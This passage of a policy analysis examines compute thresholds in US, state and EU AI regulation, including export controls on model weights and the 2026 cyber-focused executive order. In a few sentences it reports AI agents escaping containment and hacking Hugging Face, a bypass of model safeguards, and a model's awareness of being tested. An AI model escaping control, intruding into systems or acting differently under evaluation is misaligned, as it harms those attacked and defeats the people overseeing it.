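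The memorandum defined a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge of performance on widely accepted public benchmarks or similar assessments. This definition sets no minimum size and does not require any dangerous ability. The standard also rises as the field advances, so a model can stop qualifying when competitors overtake it, even though it is as dangerous as before.

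The two terms suited different tasks. An office with few testers can sensibly start with the newest and most capable models, but advice on managing risk should apply to a model for as long as people can use it. The memorandum left the order's category in place, but it showed that officials could choose models for security testing without using that category.

The memorandum instructed federal agencies and placed no duties on developers. BIS went further three months later.

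### A license to export weights

On 15 January 2025, five days before Trump revoked the order, the Bureau of Industry and Security published its AI diffusion rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also required a license to export the weights of any closed model (one whose developer has not published its weights) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May.

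BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, so it did not need the Defense Production Act or the order. It took its definition of model weights from the order and called the controlled models "dual-use", but the control did not require a model to be general or dangerous. For example, a closed weather model above the threshold would also have needed a license.

BIS controlled weights because they are easy to copy. If a terrorist group obtained one set, it could keep the model's abilities permanently and pass them on. BIS therefore adopted a presumption of denial for most of the world, meaning that it would normally refuse a license. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, received much better treatment, but Poland, a NATO member, did not.

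If Alder had finished training its model with 2 × 10^26 operations and kept the weights private, its options under the rule would have varied widely.

| What Alder wants to do | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| Let customers abroad use the model over the internet | No new restriction |
| Send the weights to a Japanese company in Japan | Allowed without a license, with security measures |
| Store the weights at its own data center in Brazil | Allowed without a license, with security measures |
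| Send the weights to a Brazilian company in Brazil | License required; BIS would presume denial |
| Send the weights to a company in China | License required; BIS would presume denial |
| Publish the weights for anyone to download | No license required |

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over the weights of closed models that foreign companies trained on chips subject to American export controls. It warned American cloud companies to ask questions if the American subsidiary of a company from an unlisted country wanted to train a model above the threshold, because the subsidiary could receive the weights in the United States and send them to its parent abroad.

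#### Counting for a license

For the export control, BIS answered some of the questions about how to count training compute it had left open in its proposed reporting rule. It counted fine-tuning and other later training toward the total, so a company could not stay below 10^26 operations by splitting training into stages. It excluded compute used to collect and prepare the training data.

Companies that adapted an open model could add up to 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25 percent of a baseline tied to the best open model, whichever was higher, without needing a license to export the result. Most fine-tuning fits within that limit. A firm that added 7 × 10^25 operations to Llama 3.1 405B would have exceeded the limit and, counting Meta's original training, the threshold as well. If it kept the new weights private, it would have needed a license to send them to a company in Brazil.

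#### Why open weights were exempt

BIS had legal and practical reasons for the seemingly absurd result in the last row of the table, where Alder could publish its weights for everyone in Brazil but could not send them to one Brazilian company. Export regulations generally don't cover published information. The bureau also knew of no open model above 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It cited NTIA's report and concluded that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks for the time being. Small research groups, for example, use open weights to study safety and build defenses against cyberattacks.

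These reasons justified exempting the open-weight models that existed in January 2025. They were much weaker for a future open-weight model above the threshold, which the rule also exempted. BIS promised to keep monitoring the risks, but it would have had to amend the rule before it could stop the release of such a model.

The bureau also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal a model weaker than one available for download. The threshold could therefore rise as open models improved. If matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, Alder's closed model, trained with 2 × 10^26, would have been exempt.

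That calculation depends on whose training methods BIS assumed, because the rule referred to the number of operations "needed" without specifying by whom. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and a less efficient developer might have needed many times more to get the same performance. BIS planned to publish guidance, and exporters could also ask it for a ruling or rely on a technical opinion from the AI Safety Institute and the Energy Department. The exemption would therefore have required officials to compare models' abilities, a difficult task that the compute threshold was supposed to avoid.

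#### The announced rescission

The diffusion rule had its own legal basis, so revoking Executive Order 14110 did not cancel it, and the 10^26 figure that the order had introduced remained in the export regulations. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it, so the control on weights never stopped an export. Baker McKenzie (2025) noted that BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement rule but gave no dates.

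### Was a reporting figure fit to trigger a license?

When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) reused the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, it gave a better explanation for the number than anyone had publicly given for its use in the order. BIS reasoned that controlling models below the threshold would achieve little, because copies were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts also believed that models trained with 10^26 operations would make serious attacks significantly easier. BIS called compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures as they became available.

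The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the same department as BIS, was more doubtful. In draft guidance released the day BIS published the rule, it wrote that compute, data and parameter counts have "limited precision" and an uncertain relationship to misuse risk. Both positions can be right, because compute can predict general performance fairly well and dangerous skills less well. However, the government was restricting these exports because of the dangerous skills, which compute predicts less well than general performance.

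A mistake also does more damage under the export rule. If a harmless model crosses a reporting threshold, its developer only has to file reports. Under the export rule, the same developer could have lost every customer in Poland or Brazil that wanted to hold the weights itself. Heim and Koessler had defended compute only as a trigger for light duties, with relief for models that tests showed to be safe. BIS let a company escape the control by showing that its model was weaker than the best open one, but not by showing that it was harmless.

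There was still a good argument for using the compute threshold. An exporter has to know whether it needs a license before it sends anything, and it can determine that from a compute figure without testing the model. Caution also makes sense because stolen weights can't be recovered. BIS limited the burden by not restricting online access and by exempting close allies.

On balance, the 10^26 threshold was a defensible way to decide who should have to apply for a license, but a poor reason to presume denial. BIS could have required applications above the threshold and decided each one based on test results and the buyer's security. The AI Safety Institute was already running such tests for two of the companies most likely to apply.

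The government used a very different trigger in June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a license for particular items. The letter, dated 12 June, covered access to the Mythos and Fable models by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The 2025 rule did not restrict online access, and it exempted foreign staff of companies based in the United States or the listed countries. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to disable the newest versions of both models for all users.

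Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to extend export controls to models and access to them. BIS had written a control on weights in 2025 but never enforced it, so the restriction on access was the newer part. Commerce withdrew the directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

A letter that names two models cannot accidentally cover others, such as a weather model. But no developer could have known in advance that it would receive one, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive* (2026) observes that the government did not publish the order when it took effect. Under the 2025 rule, a company could have compared its estimated training compute with the threshold and had four months to prepare.

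## Checking whether the threshold finds dangerous models

A compute threshold can fail by missing a dangerous model that took little compute to train, or by catching a harmless one that took a lot. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the same difficulty for lawmakers defining a "frontier model". A definition that is too broad subjects relatively benign models to unnecessary rules. The order's threshold of 10^26 operations caught few harmless models, because hardly any model exceeded it. It was worse at finding the models that mattered, and by December 2026 some of the most capable models were below it.

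### What critics predicted

Sara Hooker, a machine learning researcher then at the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against such thresholds in a 2024 paper, *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI rules through chips, quotes her view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She thought thresholds written into law were shortsighted and would probably fail.

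Compute is only one of the things that make a model capable. Better data, better training methods and further work on a finished model also help, and developers keep improving all three. A compute threshold that separates the strongest models from the rest in one year may therefore not do so two years later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds that fine-tuning can give a model a new skill while barely changing its total training compute.

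In comments on BIS's proposed reporting rule, Omaar, of the Center for Data Innovation, warned that compute thresholds could make both kinds of error, missing high-performing models and burdening open-source projects.

*Training Compute Thresholds* argues that compute is only a first filter. This answers the complaint about false alarms fairly well, but it answers the complaint about missed models less well, because nobody follows up on a model that the filter doesn't flag.

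Defenders can also reply that better methods help large models as well as small ones. If every developer improves at the same pace, the models with the most compute stay the most capable, and a threshold set near the top still covers them. But if one developer has much better methods than another, its smaller model can be more capable than the other's larger one. Part of the dispute is therefore about how closely compute tracks capability among models of the same year, which can be measured.

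### Which models crossed 10^26

According to Epoch AI, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Trump had revoked the order the month before, so no publicly released model seems to have crossed the threshold while the order was in force. But xAI must have done at least part of the training before the revocation, and the order covered models still in training, so the threshold could have led to at least one report.

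The estimates below are all Epoch AI's.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Below |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Above |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Probably below |
| o3 | April 2025 | No figure | Unknown |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) | Unclear |
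| Grok 4 | July 2025 | About 5 × 10^26 | Above |

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above 10^26, and the plausible range for Claude Opus 4 was 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

Developers often keep their compute totals secret, so Epoch AI sometimes estimates them from test scores. It fits a curve relating compute to scores for models with known totals, then uses the curve to estimate another model's compute from its scores. To check the method, Epoch AI set aside the known totals one at a time and tried to estimate them. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the one for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is off by the same average factor, the true total could be as low as 2.9 × 10^25 or as high as 1.4 × 10^26. The higher figure is above the threshold, so outsiders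 cannot reliably tell which models a compute rule covers.

Forecasters in 2025 worried that the threshold would soon cover too many models. Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before, and warned that this could strain regulators. Both forecasts extended existing trends in computing, and neither establishes how many of the extra models would be dangerous. By 2030, a model of that size might do only routine work, such as answering customer complaints.

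### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high.

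*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, reports that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, made the same point and said many of the models had used far less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, reports that McCandlish clarified that the totals include training after the main run. Anthropic therefore did not get below the threshold by leaving out later stages.

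Kaplan attributed the result mainly to algorithmic progress. He thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, even if it didn't limit its own pace. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and the total for one run is a poor measure of what a company can build.

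If section 4.2's interim conditions had still been in force in 2026, Anthropic would not have had to report most of its new models to Commerce. Commerce might not have learned of them from the cluster reports either, since a cloud company did not have to name its customers.

"Most" allows exceptions, and Kaplan did not say which models fell on which side. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models, pointed out that the statement would still be true if Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had used more. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series and lowered that guess after the disclosure. Epoch AI's speculative figure for Claude Opus 4 also looks less likely now, because it would be odd, though not impossible, for a model from 2025 to have used more compute than most of its successors.

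xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, but, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' improved methods. A regulator ranking models by compute in 2025 would have put Grok 4 first and might have paid least attention to some models that were just as capable.

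### How better algorithms lower the number

An algorithmic improvement is a change in method that gives the same result with less computation, such as a more efficient network design or a better way to select training data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that these improvements cut the compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. Models from different periods are hard to compare because most tests become too easy within a few years or even months. Ho and colleagues therefore put the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties on one numerical scale to compare models that had never taken the same tests.

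At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations in late 2023 would take this many three years later:

10^26 ÷ 6^3 = 10^26 ÷ 216 ≈ 5 × 10^23

At the 2024 price of about $69 million for 10^26 operations, the smaller run would cost about $320,000. A cluster at the order's reporting threshold could finish it in just over three hours instead of 29 days.

Other estimates are lower. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, used a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, or about 27-fold by the end of 2026. It also gave a broader range for several kinds of AI, a tenfold gain every two to five years. The table includes the slow end of that range.

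| Time since late 2023 | Tenfold every five years | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 6.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Two years | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Three years | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The rate stayed constant for three years.
- The developer knows the best methods, many of which are trade secrets.
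- The savings are as large in small training runs as in big ones.
- Dangerous skills become cheaper at the same rate as general ability.

I would not rely on the last of these without separate tests, because a scale built from general benchmarks does not directly measure skill in virology or hacking.

 Nobody had trained a model with 10^26 operations in late 2023 either, so the starting point is hypothetical.

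### Distillation, reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. The new model can learn from worked answers with a fraction of the computation needed to discover the same skills. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and used about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1, to train several smaller open models. One with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. By the standard formula, its training before distillation had taken about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. Adding the similar total for R1's base model still leaves it far below the order's threshold of 10^26.

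Distillation weakens the threshold less when the teacher model is above the threshold and its developer has to report it. Officials would then at least know of a strong model that others could be distilled from. They would have no such warning if the teacher were foreign or also below the threshold.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Kaplan's data illustrate how much this can add to a model's capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's under different settings, so comparisons within one company are more useful.

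BIS and Anthropic both counted reinforcement learning as training, so its operations were included in the total. But it changed how much ability a model gained per operation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's own index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

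The training total does not include computation at the time of use. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it make many attempts and keep the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this could raise a model below a training threshold to the level of models above it. A model of GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation, but on one set of reasoning puzzles, performance was still improving after a 10,000-fold increase.

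A regulator could not easily count this computation toward the threshold, because the total would depend on what each user did after release. The expense gives some protection against attackers with little money, who would have to pay for the extra computation every time, but little protection against a hostile government.

### Tests for dangerous skills

General ability matters to national security mainly because dangerous skills tend to come with it, so it is better to compare compute with tests of those skills. In April 2025, the nonprofit SecureBio and its collaborators reported that o3 outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on laboratory troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. The next month, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear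 weapon. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent in July. Neither company said it had proof that its model was this dangerous, and good answers to written questions do not show that a novice could succeed in a laboratory.

Training compute does little to distinguish between these models. Epoch AI had no figure for o3, and its range for Claude Opus 4 extended above and below the threshold. If a 2026 model was more capable than Claude Opus 4 but was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, officials would have had at least as much reason to ask about it as about Claude Opus 4.

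The evidence on cyber risk also became more serious. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's frontier AI law, reported that models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases. In one 2026 incident, OpenAI agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not think the incident met the law's reporting threshold. That decision is not evidence of how much compute the model had used.

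None of this identifies a model that was both proven dangerous and below 10^26 operations. Commerce briefly restricted access to Mythos and Fable in June 2026, but those may be the Claude models that used more than 10^26. Still, the threshold would very likely have missed models with worrying skills, since some frontier models were below it and their developers were finding such skills in frontier models.

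A clear false alarm is harder to find. The closest case is Evo 2, a model that the nonprofit Arc Institute trained on DNA from many forms of life and released in February 2025. Training its 40 billion parameters on 9.3 trillion tokens took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, 22 times the order's lower threshold for biological models. To make misuse harder, the developers excluded from the training data viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. A report would still have been useful, because someone who obtained the weights might try to add the missing knowledge with further training.

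### Could Commerce have kept the number current?

The drafters can fairly defend their choice because they ordered regular updates to the interim figure, and Hooker's criticism applies better to a law that fixes the figure permanently.

Updating would have been difficult, however, because Commerce would first have had to decide the threshold's purpose. To keep finding models of the same ability, it would have had to halve the threshold about every four and a half months, assuming a sixfold yearly gain. By the time BIS proposed to keep 10^26, more than ten months after the order, an equivalent threshold would have fallen nearly fivefold.

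After three years of such cuts, the threshold would be less than twice the estimated compute of Gemma-7B, a small open model from 2024. It would cover many harmless models, and the argument that only rich companies had to report would no longer hold.

If Commerce instead wanted to find only the largest models, it had to raise the threshold, because the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, by Epoch AI's estimate. Models with abilities that had worried officials a few years earlier would then fall below the threshold. Better administration cannot remove this conflict, because Commerce cannot lower a single threshold as efficiency improves and also raise it as the largest models grow.

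California's law is a useful comparison because it uses the same 10^26 figure and requires a yearly review. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must make its first recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These sensible criteria mostly favor compute. But even an annual change would allow a sixfold drift between reviews, by Ho and colleagues' estimate, and the legislature would still have to act on the department's advice.

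Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 operations, according to 机器之心. A tenfold cut would offset about 15 months of progress at the sixfold rate, or 25 months at the threefold rate. In a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, objected that a bill with this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he compared the threshold with leading models at roughly 10^27 operations.

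That comparison is misleading for most recent Claude models, given what Kaplan disclosed four days after those remarks. Sacks's concern about smaller firms is more reasonable, because 10^25 operations cost only about $7 million at 2024 prices.

Commerce could have tied the threshold to a formula to avoid writing a new rule for each update. But the formula would need a rate, and the estimates above imply anything from a fourfold to a 216-fold gain over the same three years. Regular updates might have kept the threshold useful for a few years, but they would not have made it a dependable test for danger.

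### Thresholds on spending or ability

Some lawmakers have tried to identify companies by their spending or revenue. Michigan's House Bill 4668 has no compute threshold and covers any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on one model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. California kept its compute threshold but reserved its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had earlier proposed a $100 million revenue test to avoid overburdening small start-ups.

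Unlike the compute of a single run, total spending can include the experiments and synthetic data that Kaplan considers important. A company that still spends heavily on research therefore cannot avoid a spending threshold by making its final run more efficient. Spending is also easy to know in advance, and accountants can check it.

The result of a spending test depends on which costs it includes. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at about $5.6 million, just above Michigan's figure for one model, but that excluded earlier research and experiments. A spending rule would also miss a small group that cheaply adapts another developer's open model. Revenue is a poor sign of danger, since a new laboratory can have billions of dollars from investors and almost no sales. Spending and revenue are more useful for finding companies that can afford to answer questions than for deciding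 which of their models are dangerous.

A capability-based trigger, which applies when a model reaches a set score or shows a set ability in testing, comes closer to what the government wants to know. It would have covered an efficient model with dangerous skills and left out a large weather model. But developers cannot test a model before it exists, and scores are uncertain. On Epoch AI's index, for example, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 in November 2025, with an uncertainty range from 151.5 to 158.4, so a legal threshold of 155 would have left its status unclear.

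Measurement may also be getting harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached that conclusion about skills that could speed up AI research. According to 机器之心, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest among four recent Claude models for awareness that it was being tested, which makes its good behavior in tests harder to interpret.

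Kaplan argues that companies would be reluctant to lower a broad capability score, because they would have to make the product worse or lie about it. This argument is persuasive for a broad score but less so for a narrow test of biological or cyber skills, because a developer could suppress a model's answers on those subjects without losing many customers.

Pretraining loss is another candidate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers use it to help set common limits on how fast they advance. It gives an early warning because developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. But a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan points out that developers could also make their loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, because customers do not pay for low loss.

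The most promising arrangement would still use a first filter followed by tests, but it would filter by spending or a company's total compute instead of the compute of a single training run. Questioning the whole company would also cover models it uses only internally, which can be stronger than the ones it releases. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could test internal models before the public or a regulator would otherwise hear of them.

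## Replacing the category after the order was revoked

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 without giving a reason specific to AI. He did so through Executive Order 14148, signed on 20 January 2025, which cancelled 78 of Joe Biden's orders and memoranda. In its opening, he criticized "unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and discussed diversity programs, the border and climate policy. Executive Order 14110 appeared only in the list of cancelled documents.

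Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. It made American dominance in AI the national policy and called for systems free from ideological bias. It also directed the President's advisers on science, AI and national security to review every action agencies had taken under the revoked order and identify any that conflicted with the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions. A White House fact sheet called Biden's requirements for companies unnecessarily burdensome.

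The complaint about burden applies poorly to section 4.2, since BIS had expected its reporting rule to cover at most 15 companies. The complaint about ideology concerned other parts of the order, such as those on civil rights. Opponents of the reports had a better argument, that reporting might lead to licensing, but it appears in neither of Trump's orders.

BIS did not proceed with the quarterly reports. Commerce kept the AI Safety Institute after the policy change but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The center continued to test models by agreement with their developers.

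### State laws that kept 10^26

California put the order's compute threshold into a statute eight months after the revocation. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. BIS's reporting proposal had left unclear whether those later stages counted.

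Any developer of such a model must publish a report on the model's intended uses, and any restrictions on them, when releasing it. The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

A developer with annual revenue above $500 million has further duties:

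- It must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.
- It must publish summaries of its risk assessments for each new frontier model.
- It must regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation by one of these larger companies. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

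Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must involve a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of a few listed dangers, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. These dangers resemble the examples in section 3(k), but the California law applies to a developer based on its model's compute total, without requiring proof that the model is dangerous.

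California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose information mostly at release and mostly to the public. Section 4.2 required confidential reports, starting when a developer planned to train a model. The public therefore learns more under SB 53 than it would have from BIS, but officials learn about a coming model later. Developers can withhold trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

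New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same 10^26 figure. The version the legislature passed in June would have banned large developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's. From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers, and penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

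By June 2026 Illinois had a similar bill awaiting signature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Trump administration had issued an executive order in December 2025 that sought to preempt state AI rules and a plan in March 2026 that urged Congress to set one national standard, according to the Hoover Institution. California's law stayed in force because an executive order cannot repeal a state's statute.

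In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also used the figure in a proposed bill, which would have applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Biometric Update reports that the Secretary of Energy could have proposed a different definition, but it would have taken effect only through a joint resolution of Congress. This requirement would have protected developers from sudden changes by officials. It would also have made the threshold very slow to update, although better algorithms were already allowing capable models to be trained with fewer operations than the threshold.

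### The European Union's presumption

The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold ten times lower than the order's and attaches heavier duties to it. The act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations belong to a class with "systemic risk". A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for that class, or of learning that it will.

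A company can contest the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate models below the compute threshold. American developers could not contest their classification this way under section 4.2's interim conditions, and they cannot in California.

Developers of models in this class must evaluate and red-team them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission has been able to impose them since August 2026.

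Suppose Alder, the fictional developer used earlier, trains its model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells access in California and Europe. It would have legal duties in both. If better methods let it train an equally capable model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the new model would fall outside California's category but within Europe's. Europe's lower threshold has covered more of the strong models, but it also includes some that are no longer near the frontier.

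### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order focused on a single danger, AI that can break into computers. The federal government did not return to classifying models by the computing power used to train them.

#### What prompted it

Anthropic had announced a model called Mythos Preview in April. It gave access only to about 50 partners, through a program called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes the release as part of the motivation for the order. Banks, hospitals and utilities could use such a model to find holes in their own systems, but attackers could use it to find them first.

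White House staff disagreed about how strict the order should be. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days of mandatory testing and that the administration scrapped it in May. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that David Sacks, by then outside the White House, won a shorter, voluntary 30-day window while others were pushing for a mandatory one. Trump had not been keen on the earlier version.

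#### The test and the designation

Section 3 of *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The order assigned this work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

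The order contains no other definition. It sets no minimum number of parameters or operations and does not require the model to be general. A small model that was exceptionally good at hacking could qualify, though section 3(k) of the 2023 order would have excluded it for its size. A model that could guide a novice through making a biological virus would not qualify unless it was also good at cyberattacks.

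The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Grammatically, the phrase seems to refer to setting the threshold. When a developer asks whether a particular model crosses it, the order leaves that decision to "the Federal Government". Most readers assign both decisions to the director. Tech Policy Press, for example, expects the director to make the final decision on whether a model crosses the threshold.

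Developers cannot opt out of that judgment. Breaking Defense (2026) points out that the NSA may assess a model and might not tell its developer the result, because the order requires officials to share assessments only "as appropriate". In practice, the agency would need access to test an unreleased model, so it could designate mainly released models against a developer's wishes. The order attaches no duty to the label, but a developer might still worry about what another agency would do with it.

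#### Access before release

A developer that joins the voluntary framework can ask whether a model in development qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, not when the public does.

If Alder finished training on 20 September and planned to give the model to a few banks and utilities on 20 October, the government could have the model for the 30 days in between. Alder could open it to the public on 1 November. Under BIS's proposed reporting rule, Alder's answers about the finished model would not have been due until 24 November.

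The order also treats these models as tools for defense. Officials must help state authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A separate clearinghouse coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The order thus restores some of the 2019–2021 emphasis on adoption within a policy about dangerous models. Three days after signing it, Trump issued memorandum NSPM-11 on making frontier models widely available to national security staff.

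#### The clause against licensing

Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as their authority to require a license. Section 5 expressly preserves the authority that other laws give agencies, and Commerce used one of those laws ten days after the signing.

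### The law behind the June suspension

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June 2026 restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, a version of the same technology that Anthropic had made safer for general use. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) describes the measure as export controls but does not identify the statute Commerce relied on.

Mayer Brown found two legal grounds in Commerce's letter. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second was section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern such as China and Russia. Commerce did not rely on the Defense Production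 Act or Executive Order 14409.

The government reportedly acted after an American company warned senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. A user who bypassed them could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write working attacks. This gives the concern about foreign intelligence services some factual basis. It is harder to explain why the restriction covered every foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

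Commerce had already used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. Those letters concerned shipped goods, whereas a person who types a question to Fable 5 receives only an answer, and the model stays on a server.

In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies still rely on those opinions. Congress was considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that at least some lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power.

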